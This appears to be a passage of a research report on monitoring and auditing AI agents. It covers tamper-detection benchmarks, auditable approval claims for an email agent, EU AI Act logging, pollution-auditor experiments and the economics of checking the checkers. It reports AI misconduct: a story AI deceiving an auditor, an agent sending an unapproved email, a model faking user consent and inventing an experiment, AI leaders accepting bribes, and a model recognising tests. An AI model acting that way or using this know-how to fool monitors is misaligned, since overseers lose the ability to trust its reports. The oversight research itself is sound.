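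The Alignment Research Center later held a competition for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes one proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. The proposal uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera to hide its theft. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator can give different ones. The reward would therefore count against a pure human simulator, but it would not by itself make a reporter truthful, because an answer can vary with hidden facts and still be wrong.

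### Testing detectors of tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned this thought experiment into tests on language models. They built four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of the same outcome. In some examples, every measurement is positive even though the outcome did not occur.

| Dataset | Outcome in question | Measurements | How they can all mislead |
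|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A "diamond" is still in a list after a short program runs | Shine, hardness and a printed description of the contents | The program adds a decoy or rewrites the measuring functions |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and an analysis of transactions | The AI deceives the auditor |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Positive emotions, predictions and film references in the edited text | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
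| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Whether it passes each listed test | A faulty program passes all of them |

In one example from the vault, the program fixes the shine reading at 5, makes the printed description always mention a diamond, adds a rock as hard as a diamond, and then removes the diamond. All three measurements are positive, so a majority vote among them would not reveal that the diamond is gone.

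Each dataset has two parts. In the trusted part, all the measurements are correct, as they might be when people understand everything an AI is doing. In the untrusted part, the measurements may be wrong, and the detector is trained without access to the true outcomes. The vault dataset has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. The diamond was there in 40% of the untrusted examples, and another 10% were fakes in which every measurement was positive.

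The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to extract from it whether the outcome had really occurred. They compared simple baselines, such as training only on trusted examples, with four main methods:

- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise examples whose measurements disagree. If failed tampering leaves traces that successful tampering shares, the classifier may recognise both.
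- Dirtiness probing trains a classifier to separate trusted positive examples from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look the most unlike the trusted examples.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then trains a classifier on what remains.
- Exclusion fine-tuning leaves some examples out of one part of the training, so that the model has less opportunity to connect signs of tampering with its overall prediction.

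A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The middle column below uses the same kind of score to show how well the model could predict the individual measurements.

| Dataset | Predicting measurements | Detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
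| Generated stories | 0.92 | Probing for tampering did best; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Probing for tampering and dirtiness probing beat the simple baselines |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No method beat the simplest baselines |

The researchers also trained a classifier on the true outcomes, which a real overseer would not have, to estimate the best achievable score. For the vault examples, the paper's results section says none of the other methods came close to this score, but its summary and discussion say they nearly matched it. The paper consistently reports a large gap on text properties and function correctness.

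The methods may have failed on these two datasets because the examples contain no clear traces of failed tampering, or because the model had trouble predicting the measurements, especially for function correctness, or both. The vault examples, where detection worked best, are the least realistic of the four. The researchers wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, so no AI was trying to avoid detection. If developers trained an agent against one of these detectors, the agent might learn forms of tampering that the detector misses.

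Researchers have more recently tried to read what much larger models represent. Anthropic's 2026 translation tool, which indicated that a model was inventing an experiment, does part of what the reporter in the vault thought experiment is meant to do. The researchers could confirm the tool's output because the model had no means of running code, so this case resembles the easy ones in the thought experiment, where people already know the answer. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the tool would be right about a theft that nobody could see.

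Even a perfect translator would report only what the model believes, and the internal judgements that Gorbett and colleagues read were sometimes wrong. If an agent has misread a sensor, a truthful report of its beliefs will repeat the error.

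## One claim about an agent's emails, and what the law on logs requires

The monitors described so far had a definite question to check, such as whether a payment went to the right account. Companies often describe their agents in looser terms. For example, a firm may tell its customers that "a person approves every external email". To check this, an auditor must first work out what the statement covers and which records could prove it wrong.

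*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through this example. The firm's agent can read, summarise and email the documents in one folder. Zhao invented the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates how to reason from evidence but provides no data on how agents behave.

### Turning the statement into a checkable claim

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict and the auditor can obtain the records it names. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test. The idea comes from professional auditing, where auditors establish that suitable criteria exist and that the evidence is available before they check a statement.

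| Element | The firm's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent emails an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorisation server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
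| Decision rule | Contradicted, supported or undecidable, as explained below |

A grant is a permission that the authorisation server issues as a signed token. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, a program that computes its own hash of each attachment. Teams other than the agent's run the server and the gateway.

The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one of these emails broke the policy. If the violation is that something was missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records include every email the claim covers and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor abstains and names the missing record.

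The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It excludes emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Customers might object to both limits, but they can at least see them. Settling the wording in advance also stops the firm from changing what "approves" means after an awkward email is discovered.

### Five states of evidence

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
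|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration | Undecidable for March |
| B | Three matching records of email tx-19 | This email complied |
| C | The delivery of email tx-23 and a click in the agent's chat window, but no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31, with no grant named and part of the grant log lost | Undecidable for this email |
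| E | A fourth email in the gateway's log that is missing from the agent's | Undecidable for this email |

In state A, the configuration includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That permission is a reason to tighten the settings, but it doesn't show what the agent sent in March.

State B has evidence from all three writers. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the authorisation server recorded that a user called Alvarez had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The agent logged the email three seconds later and named that grant. One second after that, the gateway recorded delivery to the same recipient with a matching hash. This email therefore complied, but the March claim still depends on all the other emails.

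Two days later, the agent sent tx-23 to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's name but no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. This email alone contradicts the claim for the whole of March.

In state D, the agent's log lists no grant for tx-31 and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so Zhao argues that reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

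This is fair to an honest firm, but it gives a dishonest one a reason to lose logs. If the firm had lost the grant log for the afternoon of 6 March, tx-23 would have been undecidable too, and nothing would have contradicted the March claim. An "undecidable" verdict therefore needs consequences of its own, such as suspending the agent's access to email until the records are reliable.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every hash matches. But it lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but that matters only if the agent sent it. If the gateway also recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could tell whether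 the agent did.

### Why refuting the claim is easier than supporting it

Suppose the agent sent 200 emails with attachments in March. To refute the claim, an auditor needs to establish only that the agent sent one of them and that no grant covered it, even if records about the other 199 are missing.

Matching 199 emails to valid grants doesn't support the claim, because the 200th might not have had a valid grant. Even 200 matches aren't enough if the agent could have sent a 201st email that appears in no record. The auditor would have the same evidence whether or not that email existed, so a sound rule would have to abstain, as the swarm's monitor did.

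Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no sound rule can return "supported" if a violation could always have taken place without changing any independent record. Signatures and hash chains on the agent's log don't change this. A "supported" verdict requires an independent record that would reveal any violation, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass.

The two verdicts require different records to be complete. To contradict the claim with tx-23, the auditor needs a complete grant log for the period when someone could have approved that email. To support the claim, the auditor needs a complete record of the month's emails and a grant for each one. A known gap in the grant log may leave some emails undecidable, but it doesn't undermine the grants the auditor has found.

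### What a click can prove

The agent's log contains the confirmation of tx-23, but the entry records only a user name and a time, not what the chat window displayed. The firm might still cite the entry to argue that Alvarez did approve tx-23.

Suppose the window had asked, "Send the summary to the client's lawyer?", Alvarez had clicked "yes", and the agent had then emailed a different document to a journalist. Its log could have contained the same confirmation. If the agent had instead needed a grant naming the lawyer's address and the hash of the summary, neither value would have matched the email it sent. Zhao calls this binding an approval to an action's arguments, the values that determine its effect.

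Who wrote a record matters as much as its contents. The agent's own interface recorded the click, so an auditor who uses that record is relying on the agent's own report that a person agreed. Anthropic's model passed a check of this kind by supplying consent its user had never written. A more detailed confirmation would not solve this problem if the agent still wrote it. Zhao proves that no sound rule can support the claim unless the independent records show an approval with the values the policy requires.

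A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, takes a similar position. Zhao reports that the September 2026 draft, *AI Identity Management System*, states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from an authorisation server.

A grant shows that someone signed in as Alvarez approved a recipient and a hash, but not that Alvarez read the document or understood the consequences. Alvarez may also have wanted to send tx-23 even though there is no grant for it. Requiring a separate approval for every email might make matters worse, since people who get many requests may stop reading them. Zhao therefore suggests approving a limited batch of emails through the server, which an auditor can still check.

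### If the gateway is corrupted too

Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent them. The proofs also assume that the independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, that the agent's side can't alter those records, and that whoever signs in to an account is its owner.

The most important assumption is that the independent writers are accurate. The table shows what can happen without this assumption, supposing that the three records agree on every other email and that all those other emails complied.

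| What goes wrong | Verdict on the March claim | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway and the agent both leave out an email that nobody approved | Supported | False clear |
| The agent sends the wrong document, and both logs give the approved document's hash | Supported | False clear |
| The gateway attributes an employee's email to the agent, and no grant covers it | Contradicted | False alarm |
| The authorisation server adds a grant that nobody approved | Supported | False clear |
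| The authorisation server loses a grant, but its log appears complete | Contradicted | False alarm |

In the first row, an honest authorisation server can't help, because it records grants and the emails don't pass through it. Both logs could also omit the same email accidentally, because they rely on the same faulty software.

The assumption is more plausible for some threats than for others. An agent that can write only to its own log can't change the gateway's, but one with administrator access to the firm's network might be able to change both. The identity team and the IT department, which export the independent logs for the auditor, also work for the same firm as the agent's team. Separating the teams protects the firm from a careless agent or a dishonest team, but it offers less protection to a customer who suspects the management.

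The recipient's email provider has another record of each delivery, which the firm doesn't control. An auditor could use it to check emails that the firm has disclosed. But if an email is missing from both of the firm's logs, the auditor won't know which provider to ask.

### Claims about policies and test results

Zhao applies the same method to other common statements. "The agent follows policy P" can be checked only if the records contain the fields the policy refers to. A rule against disclosing identifying information is harder to check, because someone has to judge the meaning of each message. A firm that describes its logs as "complete and tamper-proof" can offer an independent record and a checkpoint held by another party, but these can't prove that tampering is impossible.

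A claim about a test result also needs to include what the developer tested and what a trivial method would have scored. Zhao's example is a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, on which a tool must flag agents with more access than their task requires. One set of rules scores 0.654 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while flagging every configuration scores 0.601. By source, the rules score between 0.411 and 0.961, and on two of the six they do slightly worse than flagging everything. Even the 0.961 is little evidence that the rules detect excess access, because a rule that considers only the order of entries in the configuration scores 1 on that source.

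Zhao has not tested the method for auditing claims. A suitable test would plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the evidence, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs of what an AI system does only if the system is high-risk. High-risk systems are those that have certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, or that form part of certain regulated products. An agent that summarises and emails documents may fall outside both groups.

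The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major modifications, and help companies monitor the system in use. The article doesn't specify who or what must write them. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, describes this as a requirement for internal logging mechanisms. If that is right, a log written by the agent's own harness could meet the requirement.

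The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers, which put systems on the market, and deployers, which use them. Article 14 has no general requirement to record each approval, and a log of clicks would not show that anyone was alert to the bias.

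The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those two people. This is the closest the two articles come to requiring an approval tied to a particular decision, but they still don't require anyone outside the system to write the record. The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under the law.

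The Act requires both providers and deployers to keep the logs that an AI system generates automatically, to the extent that they control them. They must keep these logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The duty on providers appears in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, and the duty on deployers appears in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

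If the email agent were high-risk, these articles would cover its own log. The March verdict also depended on the gateway's log and the grant log, which the articles may not cover because other systems generate them. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short enough that a firm could delete its record of tx-23 in September, before an auditor arrived in October.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards and national oversight bodies were late.

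| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already in use before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether an agent already in use is covered may depend on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change.

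### What the draft standards add

Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details of Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that foundation to the Act. Once the EU formally cites a European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

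Neither standard was final in September 2026. Zhao lists the international one as a final draft and the European one as under approval. CEN, the European standards body, plans publication for May and June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

The draft international standard in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) allows logs to come from the AI system, its users or observers outside it, and the logging software can be internal or external. The draft does not require anyone outside the system to write logs. According to VDE, each organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete them.

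The European draft relies more heavily on the system's own logs. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, dated May 2026, requires the AI system to be able to record events automatically. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning from logs the system itself generated. In state E, a reconstruction from the agent's log would have left out the fourth email.

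Two of the draft's definitions could nevertheless help an auditor. An "event" includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing approval could count as an event. "Integrity" means accuracy and completeness, so a log with a missing email lacks integrity even if its hash chain is valid.

The IETF draft comes closer to specifying who writes the record, at least for approvals, because the authorisation server issues the grants. It also requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao points out that the draft's seven minimum fields include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent sent an email, but not to whom. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

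Researchers, AI developers and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability, traceable identity and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. Zhao's proposals are more specific. Standards could require each deployment to name a second writer for every type of consequential action, to compare the two records routinely, and to specify the arguments each approval covers. For the email agent, Zhao recommends that the gateway check for a matching grant before it delivers a message, which would have stopped tx-23 from leaving the firm.

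## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the problem of checking the checker

An auditor who checks a company's claims is also an observer. In most industries the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may lose the client. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this conflict of interest distorted reports on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and tested a remedy.

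### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator considered the audits unreliable and made little use of them, although the rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports.

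The low price of audits was one reason to doubt them. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. For what they were paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest had a new one:

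- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

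Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare two readings of the same pollutant at the same factory.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
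| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, then, about 29% of readings were false clears, and the new system eliminated roughly 80% of them. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For dust and other airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. A reading just below the limit passes, and may attract less attention than one that makes a factory look remarkably clean.

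An honest auditor's reading can differ from a back-check, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. But this was true under both systems, so it can't easily explain the improvement. Differences in auditor quality can't easily explain it either, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories under the new one.

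Factories polluted less in response to the more accurate reports. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the limit, but usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The average also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

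The experiment tested the new system as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central pay or back-checks each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this pay had its own effect. But the change applied to every factory in the new system at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison.

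### What keeps an auditor honest

Suppose a factory offers an auditor a bribe *b* for a false report. With probability *p*, a back-check exposes the report and the auditor pays a penalty *F*, such as lost pay or a lost licence. The auditor gains *b* for certain and loses *pF* on average, so an auditor who cares only about money stays honest if

*pF* ≥ *b*.

If the regulator back-checks 20% of reports and the penalty for a false one is 100,000 rupees, a false report costs the auditor 20,000 on average. The auditor will refuse a bribe of 15,000 but accept one of 30,000. The regulator can remove the profit from the larger bribe by raising the penalty to 150,000 or back-checking 30% of reports.

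The parts of the Gujarat package change different terms of this formula. Under the old system, the reward *b* could be next year's contract. Random assignment and central pay stopped the factory from offering that reward, back-checks raised *p*, and pay for accuracy raised *F*. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them, and back-checks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still won customers.

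An auditor who invents readings also saves the cost of taking them, *c*, so the full condition is *pF* ≥ *b* + *c*. The researchers put that cost at about 26,000 rupees for travel, samples and laboratory work. If 20% of reports were back-checked, the penalty would have to be at least 130,000 rupees even without a bribe. An auditor with ten factories who dropped from the highest pay band to the lowest would lose 175,000 rupees, though a single false report might not cause that drop.

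All this assumes that the back-checker is honest. An auditor caught filing a false report would pay the back-checker up to *F* to keep it quiet. Suppose the penalty is 150,000 rupees but the back-checker will stay silent for 50,000. Getting caught then costs the auditor only 50,000, so a false report costs 10,000 on average, and the factory's bribe of 30,000 is worth taking again.

The regulator could hire a second checker to repeat 20% of the back-checker's work, but that checker might also take bribes. The table shows the penalties needed if everyone in the chain can be bribed.

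| Who must stay honest | Largest bribe to expect (rupees) | Penalty needed (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Back-checker | 150,000 | 750,000 |
| Second checker | 750,000 | 3,750,000 |
| Third checker | 3,750,000 | 18,750,000 |

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges were the last checkers. Their licences didn't allow them to audit these factories, so none of the factories were clients they had to please. But the study relied on the colleges' honesty twice, because they did the back-checks and most of the final pollution survey. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade in the long run if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

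### Economists on guarding the guardians

Modgil and colleagues left this regress open in their contract monitor, but economists have studied it since at least the 1980s. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers organisations in which a supervisor reports on a worker to an owner, and argues that coalitions within the hierarchy can greatly reduce both supervision and communication. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish two kinds of bribe. A worker can pay the supervisor to misreport a finding, or pay in advance for the supervisor to stop looking, so that there is no finding to hide.

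Leonid Hurwicz, in his 2007 Nobel lecture, proposed arranging checkers in a circle so that nobody has to find an endless supply of them. B checks A, C checks whether B did so properly, and A checks C. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that this gives A indirect control over B. For example, A could ignore C's failings if C ignores B's false reports in A's favour.

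Strulovici also proves that a chain of investigators fails if they all care only about money and any two neighbours can make a deal. Each investigator can expose the person before them, take money to stay silent, or make an accusation without investigating. An example with invented numbers shows why the sums involved keep growing.

1. The original offender faces a fine of 100 and would pay up to that much for silence. The first investigator's reward for exposing the offence must therefore be at least 100.
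2. That reward also tempts the investigator to invent an accusation. If the second investigator would expose an invented accusation half the time, the fine for making one must be at least 200.
3. The first investigator would pay up to 200 to avoid that fine, so the second investigator's reward must be at least 200, and so on.

The reward doubles at each step and passes 100,000 after ten steps. Strulovici writes that "no one" will guard the guardians if rewards have any upper limit and investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing. Under these conditions, Strulovici proves, no chain that prevents these deals can also produce truthful investigations.

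The proof assumes that no one would refuse a bribe on principle, and a single investigator who did could end the chain. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. A regulator that can't increase penalties without limit therefore needs at least one checker it can trust for reasons other than the threat of punishment, such as the colleges in the Gujarat study.

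### Ordering a violation on purpose

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010, final version 2012), Rahman avoids the need for a second checker by letting the employer know some of the answers in advance. In the opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him extra for finding a shortfall, he can report one without looking, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortfall, and on other nights only if he reports none.

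If Ann takes money one night in ten, Bob could report "no shortfall" every night and still earn nine-tenths of his wages. Checking is worthwhile for him only if the remaining tenth is worth more than the effort. Rahman's more general scheme solves this by paying more for the rarer answer.

In that scheme, an owner employs a worker, Friday, and an observer, Robinson, who reports whether Friday worked. Working takes Friday one unit of effort, and checking takes Robinson one unit. The owner secretly orders Friday to work 90% of the time and shirk the other 10%. When the owner asks Robinson to check, Robinson's pay depends on whether the report matches the order.

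| Secret order to Friday | Pay if Robinson reports "worked" | Pay if Robinson reports "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| Work (90% of the time) | 1.11 | 0 |
| Shirk (10% of the time) | 0 | 10 |

If Robinson checks, the report always matches, and Robinson earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of checking. Always reporting "worked" without checking also earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 on average, and always reporting "shirked" earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. Robinson therefore has no reason to prefer guessing. Raising both payments by 10% makes checking strictly better, with an average of 1.2 after its cost against 1.1 for guessing.

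Friday is paid only when he is told to work and Robinson confirms that he did. If the owner asks Robinson to check a quarter of the time, without telling Friday when, paying Friday 4 each time Robinson confirms his work gives him an average of 1, which just covers his cost of working.

Robinson might also find a shortcut that never changes his reports. Rahman shows that nobody needs to prevent this, because an easier method of checking still detects shirking if it produces the same reports whatever Friday does. The owner's secret orders catch any shortcut that does affect the reports, so the scheme ends the regress of monitors checking monitors.

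Some organisations already use similar tests. Rahman mentions that the US airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known.

The scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson about the order. Robinson can then send the matching report without checking, and Friday can shirk and still get paid, so both gain. Rahman proposes a version of the payments that discourages Friday from revealing the order for free, but it can't stop Robinson from buying the information.

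A limit on payments also restricts the scheme. If the owner orders Friday to shirk only 1% of the time, the reward for reporting the shirking must rise from 10 to 100. With more frequent orders, the rewards can be smaller, but the owner loses more work. The owner could also avoid paying by lying about the order afterwards, so Rahman's main model assumes that someone can verify the order. Strulovici adds that the owner and the worker could collude.

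Sometimes the owner can't order a violation. A regulator shouldn't tell a factory to pollute a river just to test whether the auditor notices. Duflo and colleagues consider back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies unpredictably anyway. An auditor who hasn't taken a sample can't know what a back-check will find.

### AI overseers that accept payments

Bribes and fines could affect AI observers even though nobody pays them a salary, because a model's instructions can give it something to gain. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games to test whether AI agents would bribe an AI leader and whether publishing the payments would help.

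Each game had five players and 15 rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. In one version, every point contributed returned half a point to each of the five players. If all five contributed everything, each ended the round with 25 points. If one player contributed nothing while the other four contributed everything, that player ended with 30 points and the others ended with 20. One player led every round and could fine the others, which gave the others a reason to contribute.

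In each game, a single model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, played every role. The researchers told all players to maximise their own points. They told some leaders to maximise the group's earnings as well, and others to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. In some games, players could also send points to the leader with a private note. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the player who sent it.

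Luna leaders were much more lenient towards players who offered to pay. The table shows the average fine for players who contributed nothing, in games where offers were private.

| Leader's instructions | No offer to the leader | Offer to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise own points | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Players chose whether to offer payments, so this comparison isn't a randomised test of bribery. Still, leaders who were told to put the group first showed the same leniency, so obedience to the instruction to earn points doesn't fully explain their leniency. Allowing payments reduced the earnings of Luna groups by 5.5% to 8.4%.

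Haiku players rarely offered payments, and leaders generally didn't lower the fines of those who did. But when payments were possible, Haiku leaders who aimed only to maximise their own points imposed higher fines, and players contributed less. Earnings in those groups fell by 11.5%, so a leader who isn't swayed by payments can still do damage by punishing badly.

The researchers then replaced one ordinary player with a program that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. They also tested disclosure, which let every player see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and fines. The table shows how disclosure changed group earnings. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

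| Leader's instructions | Luna, ordinary group | Luna, with the program | Haiku, ordinary group | Haiku, with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own points | −7.3% | −15.2% | +3.7%* | −4.5% |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | −1.5%* | −12.4% | +0.8%* | −6.1% |
| Put the group first | −2.0%* | −3.5%* | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Disclosure clearly helped in only one of the twelve cases, and it reduced earnings in most groups that included the program. In the Luna groups with the program, ordinary players offered the leader almost nothing without disclosure and nine to sixteen times as much with it. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that disclosure showed players that others were paying and that the leader let them off. Haiku players seldom copied the payments, but some contributed less after seeing that another player gave nothing.

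The players could see what the leader did but could not replace or punish the leader. In Gujarat, by contrast, the more accurate reports went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, and pollution fell mainly where that threat was serious. The games also lasted only 15 rounds, and disclosure revealed everything at once, so they can't show whether more selective disclosure would work better. The leader saw every contribution accurately, so the experiment tested corrupt enforcement, not false reporting.

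### What human remedies can do for AI observers

A back-check can expose an AI observer that gives false reports, even if the observer has nothing to lose and so can't be deterred. If ten of its reports are false and people recheck a random 20% of all its reports, the chance of finding at least one false report is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The developer can then correct or replace the model, since other copies may make the same error. As with panels of AI judges, the recheck needs evidence and judgement independent of the observer's.

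A company can also apply the idea behind Rahman's secret orders by planting known violations among an AI observer's cases and counting how many it misses. The count is informative only if the observer can't tell the planted cases from real ones, just as Robinson must not learn Friday's orders. This may be hard to ensure with models such as GPT-6 Astra, which often recognised Apollo Research's tests.

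The people who choose an AI observer may still have an incentive to pick a lenient one. A company could try several models as checkers and keep the one that raises the fewest objections, much as the factories could look for a lenient auditor. Having someone else assign the model would remove that choice, as random assignment did in Gujarat.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) survey measures that people use against collusion and propose versions for AI agents. They group the human measures into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance.

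They suggest penalizing an agent by lowering its reward during training, disabling its tools or communication channels, or excluding it from a platform. In one simulation they describe, pricing programs that learned by trial and error colluded much less as the penalty increased, and almost stopped colluding when it was large. Those programs were still learning from their rewards. A language model that has finished training won't respond the same way unless its instructions or further training make the penalty matter.

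Leniency turns colluders against each other, so it doesn't require another checker. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose giving similar immunity to the first AI agent that reports collusion and hands over its logs, with smaller benefits for later reports. They don't test this proposal, and it requires agents that respond to the prospect of a penalty.

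Their survey also gives a reason to be cautious about disclosure. Publishing information can expose corruption, but it can also help colluders monitor each other. In a container shipping case, the European Commission had companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices because the announcements could help them coordinate.

Sanctions against AI agents also require someone to identify the culprit. When agents coordinate without an explicit agreement, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused the coordination. A developer could make a small change to a penalised model and release it under a new name with a clean record. Penalising the company that deploys the agents would make renaming them less useful, but Idowu and colleagues warn that this could be unfair if the company never programmed them to collude.

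## Outside reviewers who rely on what AI companies show them

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because the engineering colleges could take their own samples. Outside reviewers of an AI company often can't do the same. Much of what they need to know, such as how often the company's own agents misbehave and whether anyone notices, exists only in the company's records. The company under review is therefore also the main observer, and it decides which records the reviewers see.

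The reviewer acts as the monitor and reaches a verdict. But the public usually sees only what the reviewer publishes, so for the public the reviewer is another observer. The company may also be able to cut parts of the review.

### Agreeing with a verdict but not with the evidence

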